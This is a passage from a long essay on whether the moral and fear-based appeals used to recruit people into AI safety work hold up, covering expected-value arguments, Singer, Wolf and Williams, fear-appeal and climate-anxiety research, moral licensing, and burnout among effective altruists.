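80,000 Hours now puts the number of workers, the easiest input to check, at "a few thousand", so 1,500 may be too low. Nobody has measured the reduction in risk.

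Equal shares are unrealistic too. If a tenth of the 1,500 produced nine-tenths of the benefit, each of the others would save about 5,900 lives instead of 53,000. A newcomer may also add less than the average, since earlier recruits should already have taken the most promising work. Finally, the field might only delay a catastrophe. A ten-year delay would give each person alive ten more years of life, perhaps a quarter of what they had left.

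The argument still holds under ordinary pessimism. After all three reductions in the table, the engineer saves 270 lives in expectation, more than most doctors could hope to. But the argument can fail once the chance of doing harm is included. AI safety researchers might help companies build more powerful systems, or reassure governments that ought to stay worried. In the last two rows, moving four percentage points of probability from help to harm turns a gain of 2,100 lives into a loss of the same size, and nobody can estimate those probabilities to within four points.

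Uncertainty about whether the work helps undermines the demand for unlimited effort more than a smaller estimate would. If the engineer doesn't know whether her project helps, working twice as hard could do twice the damage. An hour spent finding out may be far more useful than another hour of the same work, which is a good argument for Karnofsky's hesitation in 2021.

### Can morality require this much?

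Even if she does know that her work helps, many philosophers would object that a moral view is mistaken if it leaves a person no time or money of her own. They call this the demandingness objection. Singer replies that if his conclusion clashes with ordinary standards, those standards may be wrong. People who spend freely on luxuries will naturally find it extreme to give away half their income, but in a more generous society the same proposal might seem timid.

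Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" (1982) is harder for him to answer because her objection doesn't depend on how much a person sacrifices. She imagines a saint whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry isn't reading novels, learning the oboe or improving his tennis. He may be happy, but Wolf thinks his life is strangely barren, and that most people wouldn't want to be him or want their friends to be like him. She concludes that moral goodness is one kind of excellence among several, and that people can have good reasons not to pursue it as far as they can. Her argument applies even to someone who finds saving the world exciting, if he cares about nothing else. It doesn't apply to Karnofsky, because he keeps his other interests.

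A follower of Singer would say that an oboe lesson doesn't justify letting a child drown. Wolf doesn't need to deny that in a particular case. Her point is about a whole life made up of such cases, which AI risk could lead to.

Bernard Williams objected to the way such reasoning treats a person's convictions. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will do the research faster. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by the good and harm that result, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought it was important that George himself would be making the weapons, and that the utilitarian ignored this. He argued that asking George to set aside the convictions he has built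 his life around whenever the calculation favors it would be an attack on his integrity.

The engineer could face almost the same choice. If she turns down a job at a frontier AI company because she thinks its work is dangerous, a runner-up with fewer scruples may take it. The advisers' question about who else would do the job is useful, but on Williams's view it can't settle her choice, because she would be responsible for what she did there in a way that she isn't for what the runner-up does. Harry Potter would reject that distinction, because under heroic responsibility a person is as much at fault for what she fails to prevent as for what she does.

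### Ways to set a limit

One response is to deny that the obligation is unlimited. Under Singer's weaker principle, a person may keep whatever is morally significant. The study guide *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality* concedes that it will sometimes be unclear which interests qualify. Nearly everyone would protect time with their children and give up a third coat, but a music lesson or a trip to see friends might or might not count as morally significant.

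Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests extra weight. Singer rejects this because he thinks moral judgements have to be impartial. The extra weight would also make little difference when the stakes are this large. If the engineer counted her own life a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's, the lives of the 53,000 strangers would still count 53 times as much as hers, so she needs a limit on what she owes instead.

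Liam Murphy's idea of a fair share gives people one reason to act. It holds that a person has to do only what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. If AI safety needed $10 billion a year and a billion people could afford to help, she would owe $10 a year. Singer considered a version of this argument in which everyone gives £5 to refugees. He objected that not everyone else is giving £5, so someone who stops there knowingly leaves people to starve. That objection is strong when the next gift will definitely feed someone, but weaker when nobody knows whether it will do anything.

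Effective altruists more often argue that people do more good if they pace themselves. Suppose the engineer could work 45 hours a week for ten years, or 70 hours a week for two years before she had to quit. At 50 weeks a year, the first schedule gives 22,500 hours and the second 7,000. The calculation of one life every hour and a half also overstates the good she gives up by taking an evening off, because it gives every hour the average value. The last hour of a long day may produce only mistakes that have to be fixed later.

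This reply works well for most people, but it depends on how much time is left. If work on AI could matter for only three more years, the steady pace gives 6,750 hours of work and the frantic one gives 7,000. Someone who rests only because rest makes her productive then has no reason to rest once the deadline is close enough, whereas Wolf and Williams would say she still has one.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. The engineer's one-in-150,000 chance of preventing extinction falls well below Buffon's threshold. Without some such rule, a stranger could take anyone's wallet by promising to do enough good with it, because a large enough promised benefit outweighs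 any doubt that the stranger will deliver it.

But together the 1,500 people have a one-in-100 chance, which nobody should ignore. If each of them dismissed their own share as too small, the group would lose that chance, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the field than to the person. The field would fail that test if its chance of helping were one in a billion and the case for it rested on trillions of future people.

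80,000 Hours reasons in terms of expected value but warns its readers against "naively maximising", which means acting on a single estimate of what is good, whatever it recommends. It tells them not to break common-sense moral rules, and to choose actions that look good from several moral perspectives because any one of them could be mistaken. The collapse of FTX made the dangers of naive maximising well known within effective altruism.

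The warning clearly rules out fraud. It helps less with overwork, because an engineer who gives up her friends and her savings breaks no rule that most people would recognise. The advice about several perspectives could help her more, since Wolf's is one of them. Or she could decide in advance what share of her time and money to give, as members of Giving What We Can do with their income. Their figure of ten per cent is arbitrary, and nobody could derive it from the calculation, but it doesn't rise when somebody puts a larger number into the calculation.

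## Does alarm lead to action?

Many appeals about AI risk are what psychologists call fear appeals, messages that pair a frightening warning with a request to act. Psychologists have tested fear appeals for about sixty years, mostly on health problems such as smoking and HIV. Their experiments suggest that frightening people usually moves them a little way towards the recommended action. Fear appeals work better when they include an assurance that the action will succeed, which nobody can give about AI.

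### Managing the danger or managing the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages fail. She first published it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) and explained how it works in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

People first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then consider whether the recommended action would prevent the harm, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they can carry it out, which she calls self-efficacy.

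Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen tries to reduce the danger by taking some to the beach. Someone who is just as frightened but thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help tries to get rid of the fear instead. She may refuse to think about cancer, deny that she is at risk, or resent whoever is trying to scare her. The size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their belief in the remedy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear.

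The model also implies that a message can be too frightening for the remedy it offers. Suppose the engineer hears that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that safety research might prevent it, so she starts filling in applications. Then a friend persuades her that the chance is 90% and that nobody has a workable plan. Witte would expect her to be less likely to finish the applications, because she has more to fear and less reason to think her work would help. This may be why Yudkowsky's talk of "dignity" helps some people, even though he doesn't play down the danger.

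A good remedy achieves little if people don't feel threatened. In 1988 the US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but most people assumed that their own homes were fine and did nothing. People who already feel threatened want different information. After the Chernobyl accident, pollsters questioned people living near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11% wanted to know more about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

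Protest is hard to classify under the model. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear, along with denial, but a protest that closes the reactor removes the danger. A march to pause AI could likewise be an outlet for fear, a sensible attempt to change the law, or both.

### How well do frightening messages work?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. This means about 61% of the people who saw it scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

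Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked only at intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes, and got almost the same average, 0.31, from 158 comparisons. This is weak confirmation, because all but 15 of the comparisons came from the earlier collection, and Albarracín worked on both papers.

The averages don't show the large differences between messages. The first four figures in the table come from Tannenbaum and colleagues, and the rest come from Bigsby and Albarracín.

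| Kind of frightening message | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Includes a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| States that the recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Makes no statement about whether it works | 0.18 |
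| Concerns cancer | 0.55 |
| Concerns the environment | 0.06 |

Witte was right that people respond better when a message offers a remedy. Frightening messages without one still helped a little on average, although some researchers had predicted they would backfire. This doesn't show that hopeless messages are harmless, because a reader who sees an HIV warning that doesn't mention condoms probably knows about them already. Some appeals about AI cast doubt on the very action they recommend. Very few experimenters have told people that the remedy fails, partly because many consider it unethical. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the recommended action, too few to show what such messages do.

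Their main revision to the theory concerns Witte's expectation that a message must reassure people both that the action works and that they are capable of it (self-efficacy). In their data, the first reassurance made a clear difference and the second added nothing detectable. But only one of the 84 papers they used had varied self-efficacy separately, so they could easily have missed an effect.

If they are right, AI safety recruiters are emphasising the less useful reassurance. The engineer has often heard that she could contribute, that the course is free and that the field needs people like her, but she has heard much less evidence that the work reduces the risk. Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners always to state that the recommended action works. A doctor can honestly say this about the tetanus vaccine, but a recruiter can't say it about AI safety research, because nobody has measured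 whether the research reduces the risk.

There is also little reason to make an appeal as frightening as possible. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 groups in which experimenters compared a moderately frightening message with a very frightening one. The average difference was −0.05, with a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24. The message's emphasis mattered more. Messages that stressed only the severity of the outcome improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed the danger to the reader did change behaviour. This somewhat supports Nanda's advice to talk about a catastrophe within the listener's lifetime.

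There is much less evidence on behaviour than on intentions, which is one reason psychologists still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Some of those critics pooled eight comparisons that measured behaviour and found an average effect of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Research on vaccines has the same gap. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one, adding a frightening element made no difference.

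### Are people who worry about the climate more likely to act?

The environmental figure in the table, 0.06, should concern anyone who hopes to recruit people by alarming them about AI. It comes from only 11 comparisons, but climate change is more like AI risk than cancer is. Unlike quitting smoking, giving up flying does almost nothing to protect the person who does it.

A meta-analysis of climate anxiety by Kühner and colleagues covered 94 studies with 170,747 participants in 27 countries, according to the German news service idw's *Study* (2025). Hannes Zacher, a co-author, called climate anxiety "a double-edged sword" because it can harm well-being but also drive action.

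Climate change anxiety is often weakly linked to action. In *Climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behaviours*, the correlation ranged from 0.04, for women saving energy at home, to 0.28, for men sharing cars or using other transport. *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety* reports a correlation of 0.08 with environmental behaviour in general. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with anxiety, which is about 8% for the men's transport and less than 1% for environmental behaviour in general.

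The kind of worry also seems to matter, though studies disagree about how. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British survey, found that both concern and anxiety were associated with more activism and more changes in private life, and that anxiety accounted for part of the link between concern and action. But in a representative Spanish sample, *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* found that worry, but not anxiety, helped explain why people who took climate change seriously were more willing to act. Even committed environmental activists were not very anxious. These results suggest that an activist can be well aware of the danger without being distressed.

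*Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, a study of American students, divided climate anxiety into components. Distress and trouble functioning had little connection with action. The component that reliably predicted action was "behavioral engagement", but this finding is nearly circular because that component already describes taking action.

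Nearly all of this research measured people only once, so it can't show whether alarm or action came first. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* points out that campaigning could cause distress, by making people more aware of the problem or by exhausting them. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety* lists climate scientists, journalists and teachers among the people more prone to climate anxiety, because they regularly see information about climate change. AI safety researchers may be in the same position, so if a survey found that they were more frightened than other people, their jobs might be the cause.

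### The experiment in 63 countries

An experiment can test whether alarm causes action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree to be planted for each page completed.

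The gloomy message raised the number of people willing to share by 12.1%, the most of any of the 11 exercises, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. But people who read it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group, and none of the exercises increased tree planting in the main analysis. The gloomy message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who had been sceptical or unsure.

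Tree planting may have fallen because participants ran out of patience, since the exercises that seemed to reduce it also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them. The task also left more room for a fall than for a rise, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages. The experiment doesn't show that gloom makes people lazy, but it does give good reason to doubt that a message people want to share will also make them work.

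Harm to other outcomes can be avoided. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. Some participants imagined living in a future damaged by climate change, and others imagined the good results of acting in time. Some exercises increased both sharing and climate action without backfiring. However, the team measured action by asking people what they intended to do, such as eat more vegan meals or donate, and stating an intention takes far less effort than acting on it.

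Online videos are now one of the main ways people first hear about AI risk, and their makers can easily count views and shares. The 63-country experiment suggests that these are the figures alarm is most likely to raise. The makers also shouldn't rely on their own judgement to predict a video's other effects. In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the climate exercises would affect tree planting in the United States. Neither group did better than simple rules such as assuming that none of the exercises would have any effect.

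### Does doing one good thing excuse people from the next?

Even when an appeal succeeds, some people may do one small thing and feel that they have done enough. Psychologists call a version of this "moral licensing", in which people allow themselves to do less good, or some harm, after a good act.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported early evidence in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). Participants who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a man would suit a stereotypically male job, as though they had already proved they weren't sexist. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked people to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then to consider a donation to charity. Those who used flattering words offered about $1 on average, compared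 with $2.70 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

These differences are striking, but Sachdeva's donation experiment had only 46 participants, about 15 in each group. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), by Irene Blanken and colleagues, was based on Sachdeva's work and found no licensing. A year later they combined 91 studies of licensing and got an average effect of 0.31, about the same as for frightening messages. Published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), by Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott, tried to correct for this. One correction reduced the average to 0.18, and another to about zero.

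In the climate experiment, participants who supported climate policies more strongly, or who were willing to share the climate fact, also planted more trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this more consistent with one action encouraging another than with licensing. But this is weak evidence, because people who care about the climate will tend to do more of all these things. The pattern would appear even if sharing a fact made each of them plant slightly fewer trees. A proper test would randomly choose who gets the chance to do the first good deed.

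Moral licensing is therefore a poor basis for predicting that someone who writes to her representative will do nothing else about AI. The effect is probably small, if it exists. These experiments also have not tested the more serious possibility that someone takes a job in AI safety and, over several years, stops checking whether the work helps, which can happen even if she never feels she has earned a rest.

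### What about messages on AI?

Direct evidence on AI is scarce. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, but experiments on whether such talk leads people to act are hard to find.

The closest evidence is a poll of 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so the result is weak evidence of how most people would react. The poll may also exaggerate the change, because people who have just heard an argument know what answer the organisers hope for. Since it was anonymous, nobody can trace who later applied for a job, gave money or joined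 a campaign. If the health research applies here, giving a worried audience a convincing remedy will lead to more action than alarming it slightly more.

There is also an old argument over whether to present doing good as a duty or an opportunity. Singer and Karnofsky each explain why their own approach should motivate people, but a good experiment comparing the two as reasons to give, let alone to change career, is just as hard to find. The major field-builders could run one cheaply. If 1% of the people who receive an email about duty sign up for a course, and 1.2% of those who receive one about opportunity do, detecting the difference reliably would take about 43,000 people in each group. The 80,000 Hours newsletter easily has enough subscribers for this, and the organisation could check a year later which group had more people working in the field.

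### From a vaccination to a new career

Health campaigns usually ask for something people can do by themselves. Someone who decides to get vaccinated can do it this week, whereas an engineer who decides to work on AI safety may spend a year applying and still depend on an employer to hire them. Vaccination also protects the person who gets it, while an engineer who becomes a safety researcher hardly changes their own chance of surviving. For both reasons, alarm probably has less effect on careers than on vaccination.

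Another difference is how soon the experimenters measured the result. In about four-fifths of the groups that Tannenbaum and colleagues studied, they did so on the same day as the message. The effect seemed no weaker in the groups measured more than two weeks later, but there were only 27 of them, and two weeks is still very short compared with the time it takes to change careers.

Even so, a small effect could matter if the audience is large. Suppose a video reaches 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom would have moved into AI safety anyway. If motivation follows a bell curve and the video raises everyone's by 0.21 standard deviations, the average for repeated actions, about 720 more would move. If it raises motivation by only 0.06 standard deviations, the environmental figure, about 170 more would. These numbers are optimistic, because the effect would have to last through months of applications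 and there would have to be enough jobs for everyone.

Frightening messages had twice the effect when they recommended a one-off action rather than a repeated one, so recruiters might do better by asking for one small step at a time, such as booking a call with an adviser or applying for a course. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest testing whether campaigners can present a repeated behaviour as a one-off, but they warn that the two sorts of message may have differed in other ways. Someone still has to help a recruit take the next step after the fear has worn off, as an adviser did for Nanda.

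Fear also doesn't determine which action people take. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who observed that we can't predict from someone's fear alone whether they will sell their shares, listen to the weather report or start running. This hardly matters in a vaccination campaign, because the organizers have already decided what people should do. But of two people equally frightened of AI, one could join a frontier AI company to make its models safer while the other campaigns to shut that company down.

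## Does the appeal push people to give up too much?

Tyler Alterman discovered effective altruism in 2013 and soon took its arithmetic literally. He read an essay that proposed dead children as a unit of currency, on the assumption that $800 given to the right charity would save a child's life. Alterman could raise $800 in a couple of hours, about the length of a film, so he concluded that watching a film made him a murderer. He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He stopped making art and phoning his mother, and gave up his hope of becoming a father. When he asked the essay's author for a sequel about wasted time, the author declined and warned him that nobody could live like that without going crazy, but Alterman, who was 24, ignored the warning.

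He helped to start several of the movement's organisations and became a director at the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. After a couple of years he was running out of energy, so he allowed himself films, poetry and dancing again, provided they made him more productive. He danced by a lake in Oakland while wondering how to dance usefully, and none of these activities refreshed him. From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on a mattress and lost the will to live. He tried therapy, medication and exercise but dreaded getting better, because he would then have to turn himself back into a machine for doing good.

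Alterman began to recover when he asked where his obligation came from. He imagined that the universe had already judged him good, whatever he did next, and realised that he would still want to save a drowning child. He helped because he wanted to, not because anyone was forcing him. He also wanted love and music, and he no longer saw why the wish to help should override his other wishes.

Alterman suspects that many of the movement's most devoted members go through something similar, but nobody has counted them. He also put much of the pressure on himself and ignored good advice. Still, the argument that persuaded him included no point at which he could stop. The argument about AI doesn't include one either, and it involves much bigger numbers.

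### Impact obsession

In 2023, David Althaus, a member of the movement, and Ewelina Tur, a therapist who treats effective altruists, named this pattern "impact obsession". Both recognise it in themselves. People who have it base their self-worth on how much good they do. They keep working when they are exhausted and mistake the exhaustion for laziness. Even in their free time, they worry that they have picked the wrong project or are doing harm.

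Their standards also rise as they meet them. Someone may get a job in AI safety after years of applications, then start comparing herself with the top tenth of the field. If she gets that far, she compares herself with the field's most famous researcher. Althaus and Tur give the example of a donor who has just given $10,000. Instead of thinking about the children this could save, he works out that if he gave that much every day for thirty years, he would still have given only about 1% as much as Dustin Moskovitz.

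Althaus and Tur think that caring intensely about impact can be healthy. Two people can work the same long hours, one because she enjoys getting better at helping and treats any extra good as a bonus, the other because she would feel worthless if she stopped. Althaus and Tur think this fear of being worthless eventually damages people's creativity and output as well as their health.

The worry can also make itself worse. Suppose the engineer gets a research job and expects herself to do 40 good hours of work a week. She manages 35, worries that she is wasting a donor's money, and works at night to catch up. She sleeps badly and manages only 32 hours the next week, so she worries more and has less energy to catch up.

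The usual treatment for perfectionists is to help them value other parts of their lives. An architect who is making himself ill trying to design a perfect house will probably admit that being a good husband matters more. Someone who has spent years studying the arguments about AI risk is much harder to persuade that her marriage matters more than human survival. She may agree to take up a hobby, but only because it will help her work, and then the hobby feels empty, as Alterman's dancing did.

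### Living by other people's values

Logan Strohl, who has also recovered from burnout, argues instead that people burn out when they serve the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they do have. A woman who loves beauty, novelty and designing computer games learns that everyone might die. She reasons, correctly, that nothing she loves will survive if humanity doesn't. Over a couple of years she changes her job, friends and hobbies to suit this conclusion. This may be a good strategy, but she no longer gets any of the things that used to motivate her, and eventually she can't make herself do anything, even on a day off.

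This could happen to someone who never feels guilty or doubts her own worth, so a manager who watches only for anxious, self-critical staff would miss it. Strohl advises people to "build a life in which the real you can thrive" and give the surplus to the cause.

Some of Strohl's readers pointed out that other people find the movement a better way to express what they already cared about, and become more motivated than ever. People also can't easily tell which of their values are borrowed. Another reader doubted that effective altruists burn out any differently from other office workers. Strohl later added that the model was incomplete and that burnout probably had other causes too.

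### How much of normal life should an emergency suspend?

People who know what they value still have to decide how much of it to put on hold when the danger is real. Anna Salamon addressed this in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), after various people told her they had suspended parts of their normal lives because of AI.

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, not cleaning the house, running up credit-card debt or calling in favours, but this leaves them worse off later. Salamon thinks whether this makes sense depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to fix a problem might stay up all night, but someone with a year should sleep.

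It also depends on how well the person knows what to do. A woman who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what more money will achieve, so working excessive hours in a mind-numbing job may be worth it. Salamon thinks people without such a clear plan should mostly protect their general abilities, including their health, friendships, curiosity and skills, because they can't tell which they will need. She thinks this applies even when the problem is enormous and the deadline is close.

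When she wrote, she would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. But her advice rested more on her belief that nobody understood well how to make AI safe. She had seen people burn out over fairly random machine learning internships, and she thought this was not worth it even for the sake of AI safety. She wanted people to work on the problem and also keep their hobbies, friends and hopes of having a family. She admitted that the part about love and children was the hardest to justify, but she worried that people who shelve their deepest personal goals also lose some of their ability to care about anything else.

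An emergency can also help people by waking them up. Salamon suggests looking at how they live afterwards. Someone who learns about AI and then exercises more, makes friends and faces old conflicts is building up her abilities, while someone who lives on stimulants, in a house nobody would want to live in, and says she has no time to read a textbook is using them up. One reader admitted to finding emergencies attractive because there are no hard choices to make in a fire.

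### Leaving university and giving up on a pension

Some people have made drastic choices. Forbes reported in 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated. She found work at an AI safety organisation. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told The Atlantic the same year that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London to demand an end to the AI race.

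Journalists report such choices partly because they are rare. Only a handful of people refused food, while about 1,000 marched through London the following year. A hunger strike is also an extreme case of borrowing from the future, since the body can go without food for only a few weeks. Neither company stopped, and by Salamon's reasoning a hunger strike makes sense only if a decision is close and the strikers have good grounds to think their pressure will change it.

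Salamon doesn't discuss degrees or pensions, but her tests apply to both. Suppose a 20-year-old with two years of university left is thinking of dropping out. If the decisive events come within a year, she won't finish her degree in time for it to help. If they come in ten years, she could spend most of that time without the knowledge, friends and credentials she gave up. What she would do instead also matters. If she has an offer from a team whose work she understands, she gets something definite in exchange for the degree. If she has no plan and just can't bear to sit in lectures while the world is in danger, she would be giving up general abilities for nothing in particular. A leave of absence is better than dropping out, because she can go back if the forecasts change.

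The same goes for the engineer's pension. Suppose she is 28 and her savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, so a dollar she saves now will be worth about six dollars when she is 65. If a dollar does her as much good at either age, she should save it unless she is at least 84% sure that it will be useless by then, because she has died or AI has made everybody rich.

A short break from saving is easier to defend. If the engineer would otherwise save $10,000 every year until she is 65, stopping for three years now would cut her final savings by about a sixth. That could be a reasonable price for a fellowship or retraining. Accessible savings are also a good example of the general resources Salamon wants people to protect, since they let her leave a bad job or accept a badly paid one she believes in.

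### Does a 2027 deadline change the advice?

The deadline may now be very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

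The same group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. In the spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a person who drops out of university can't revise that decision each time a forecast changes.

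The new forecast clearly affects estimates of how long the emergency will last. It weakens the case for starting things that take many years to become useful, such as a second degree, but does little to strengthen the case for giving up sleep. Here again is the engineer's choice between working a steady 45 hours a week and working 70 until she has to quit after two years.

| How long her work can matter | Steady pace | 70-hour weeks | Gain or loss from the faster pace |
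|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,250 hours | 3,500 hours | +1,250 |
| Five years | 11,250 hours | 7,000 hours | −4,250 |

Assuming there are no other possibilities, she should choose the 70-hour weeks only if she is more than 77% sure that her work will stop mattering after a year. The forecast doesn't justify that much confidence. Even if AI can do every office job by the end of 2027, people may still have to decide who controls it and what it is for. She could do better than either schedule by working very hard for a few months, if she then actually stops.

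Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause, followed by an international agreement. If campaigners win that pause, the emergency will last longer, and the field will need people who still have the energy to use the extra time. *EA is bad for mental health (and I'm tired of pretending it's not)* asks whether burning out every AI safety worker within a few years would be worth it if AGI were five years away, and on the engineer's figures it wouldn't be.

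The other half of Salamon's argument still holds almost entirely, because nobody learns how to make AI safe just by knowing that the deadline is close. A close deadline may make some goals clearer, such as a pause. But a person who wants a pause still has to find out whether she can best help by marching, lobbying or taking a job in government, and she is more likely to choose badly if she is tired.

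### How many people does this harm?

The best recent figures on people who work on these problems come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed with 80,000 Hours in 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on AI and other existential risks, animal welfare or building the effective altruism movement, and most were about 25 to 45.

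| Reported problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for the job | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Problems at least moderately reduce their effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Only 22% reported a fear of death, far fewer than reported guilt, which suggests that more of them worry about never doing enough than about extinction. But people who struggle may have been more willing to answer a survey about struggling, and some who struggled most will already have left. Greenberg also did not give separate results for AI safety.

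Figures for the whole movement look better. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that most respondents to the movement's 2022 survey said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. More engaged members did no worse than less engaged ones, and people focused on the long-term future did no worse than those focused on the present. An earlier survey of 303 people, *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, found slightly better mental health among the more involved, though the difference could have been due to chance. The community health team suggests that friends, a sense of purpose and permission to ignore lesser problems may all help.

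These surveys are evidence against the idea that the movement makes most of its members miserable. They are much weaker evidence about people like Alterman, who had stopped answering emails by the time he was at his worst. If involvement made 95 people in 100 slightly happier and wrecked the lives of the other five, a survey would correctly find that most people benefit. The community health team accepts that the surveys probably missed people who left after bad experiences, and that the rise in worry about existential risk may have changed things since. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports that depression and anxiety were the most common problems among its 352 respondents, but the survey was designed to learn about people who were struggling, not to measure how many there were.

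The evidence on several points is only anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted the people who have given up degrees, pensions or plans for children because of AI. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes patterns he has noticed among his clients, who may not be representative because therapists mostly see people who need help. *Knowing too much alone* compares people in AI safety with climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated, but its author knows of no study that tests the comparison.

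### Is the appeal to blame?

Greenberg's percentages are high, but so are the figures for other competitive jobs. In a survey of postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% of Greenberg's respondents who had considered cutting back or leaving. Like young academics, many newcomers to AI safety move from one short post to the next and compete with very able people for few permanent jobs. If that is what wears them down, longer contracts would help more than gentler recruiting. The comparison is not very reassuring, though, because universities are notorious for poor mental health.

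Bad management can also turn hard work into burnout. An effective altruist who burned out a few years ago points out that some people can work 70 hours a week without harm because the work gives them meaning, control and thanks, while others wear out working 35. Most people eventually leave a bad job, but someone who believes lives depend on her, and whose colleagues keep telling her she is crucial to the mission, may feel she can't. The appeal that recruited her may therefore keep her in a job that bad management may have made exhausting.

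Responsibility without power has a similar effect. A person who feels responsible for whether humanity survives can hardly influence the outcome. One of Strohl's readers admires heroic responsibility and wouldn't discourage anyone from taking it on for something they care about. But he warns that it can break people who haven't accepted failure as part of life, and says that most of history's heroes did not have happy endings.

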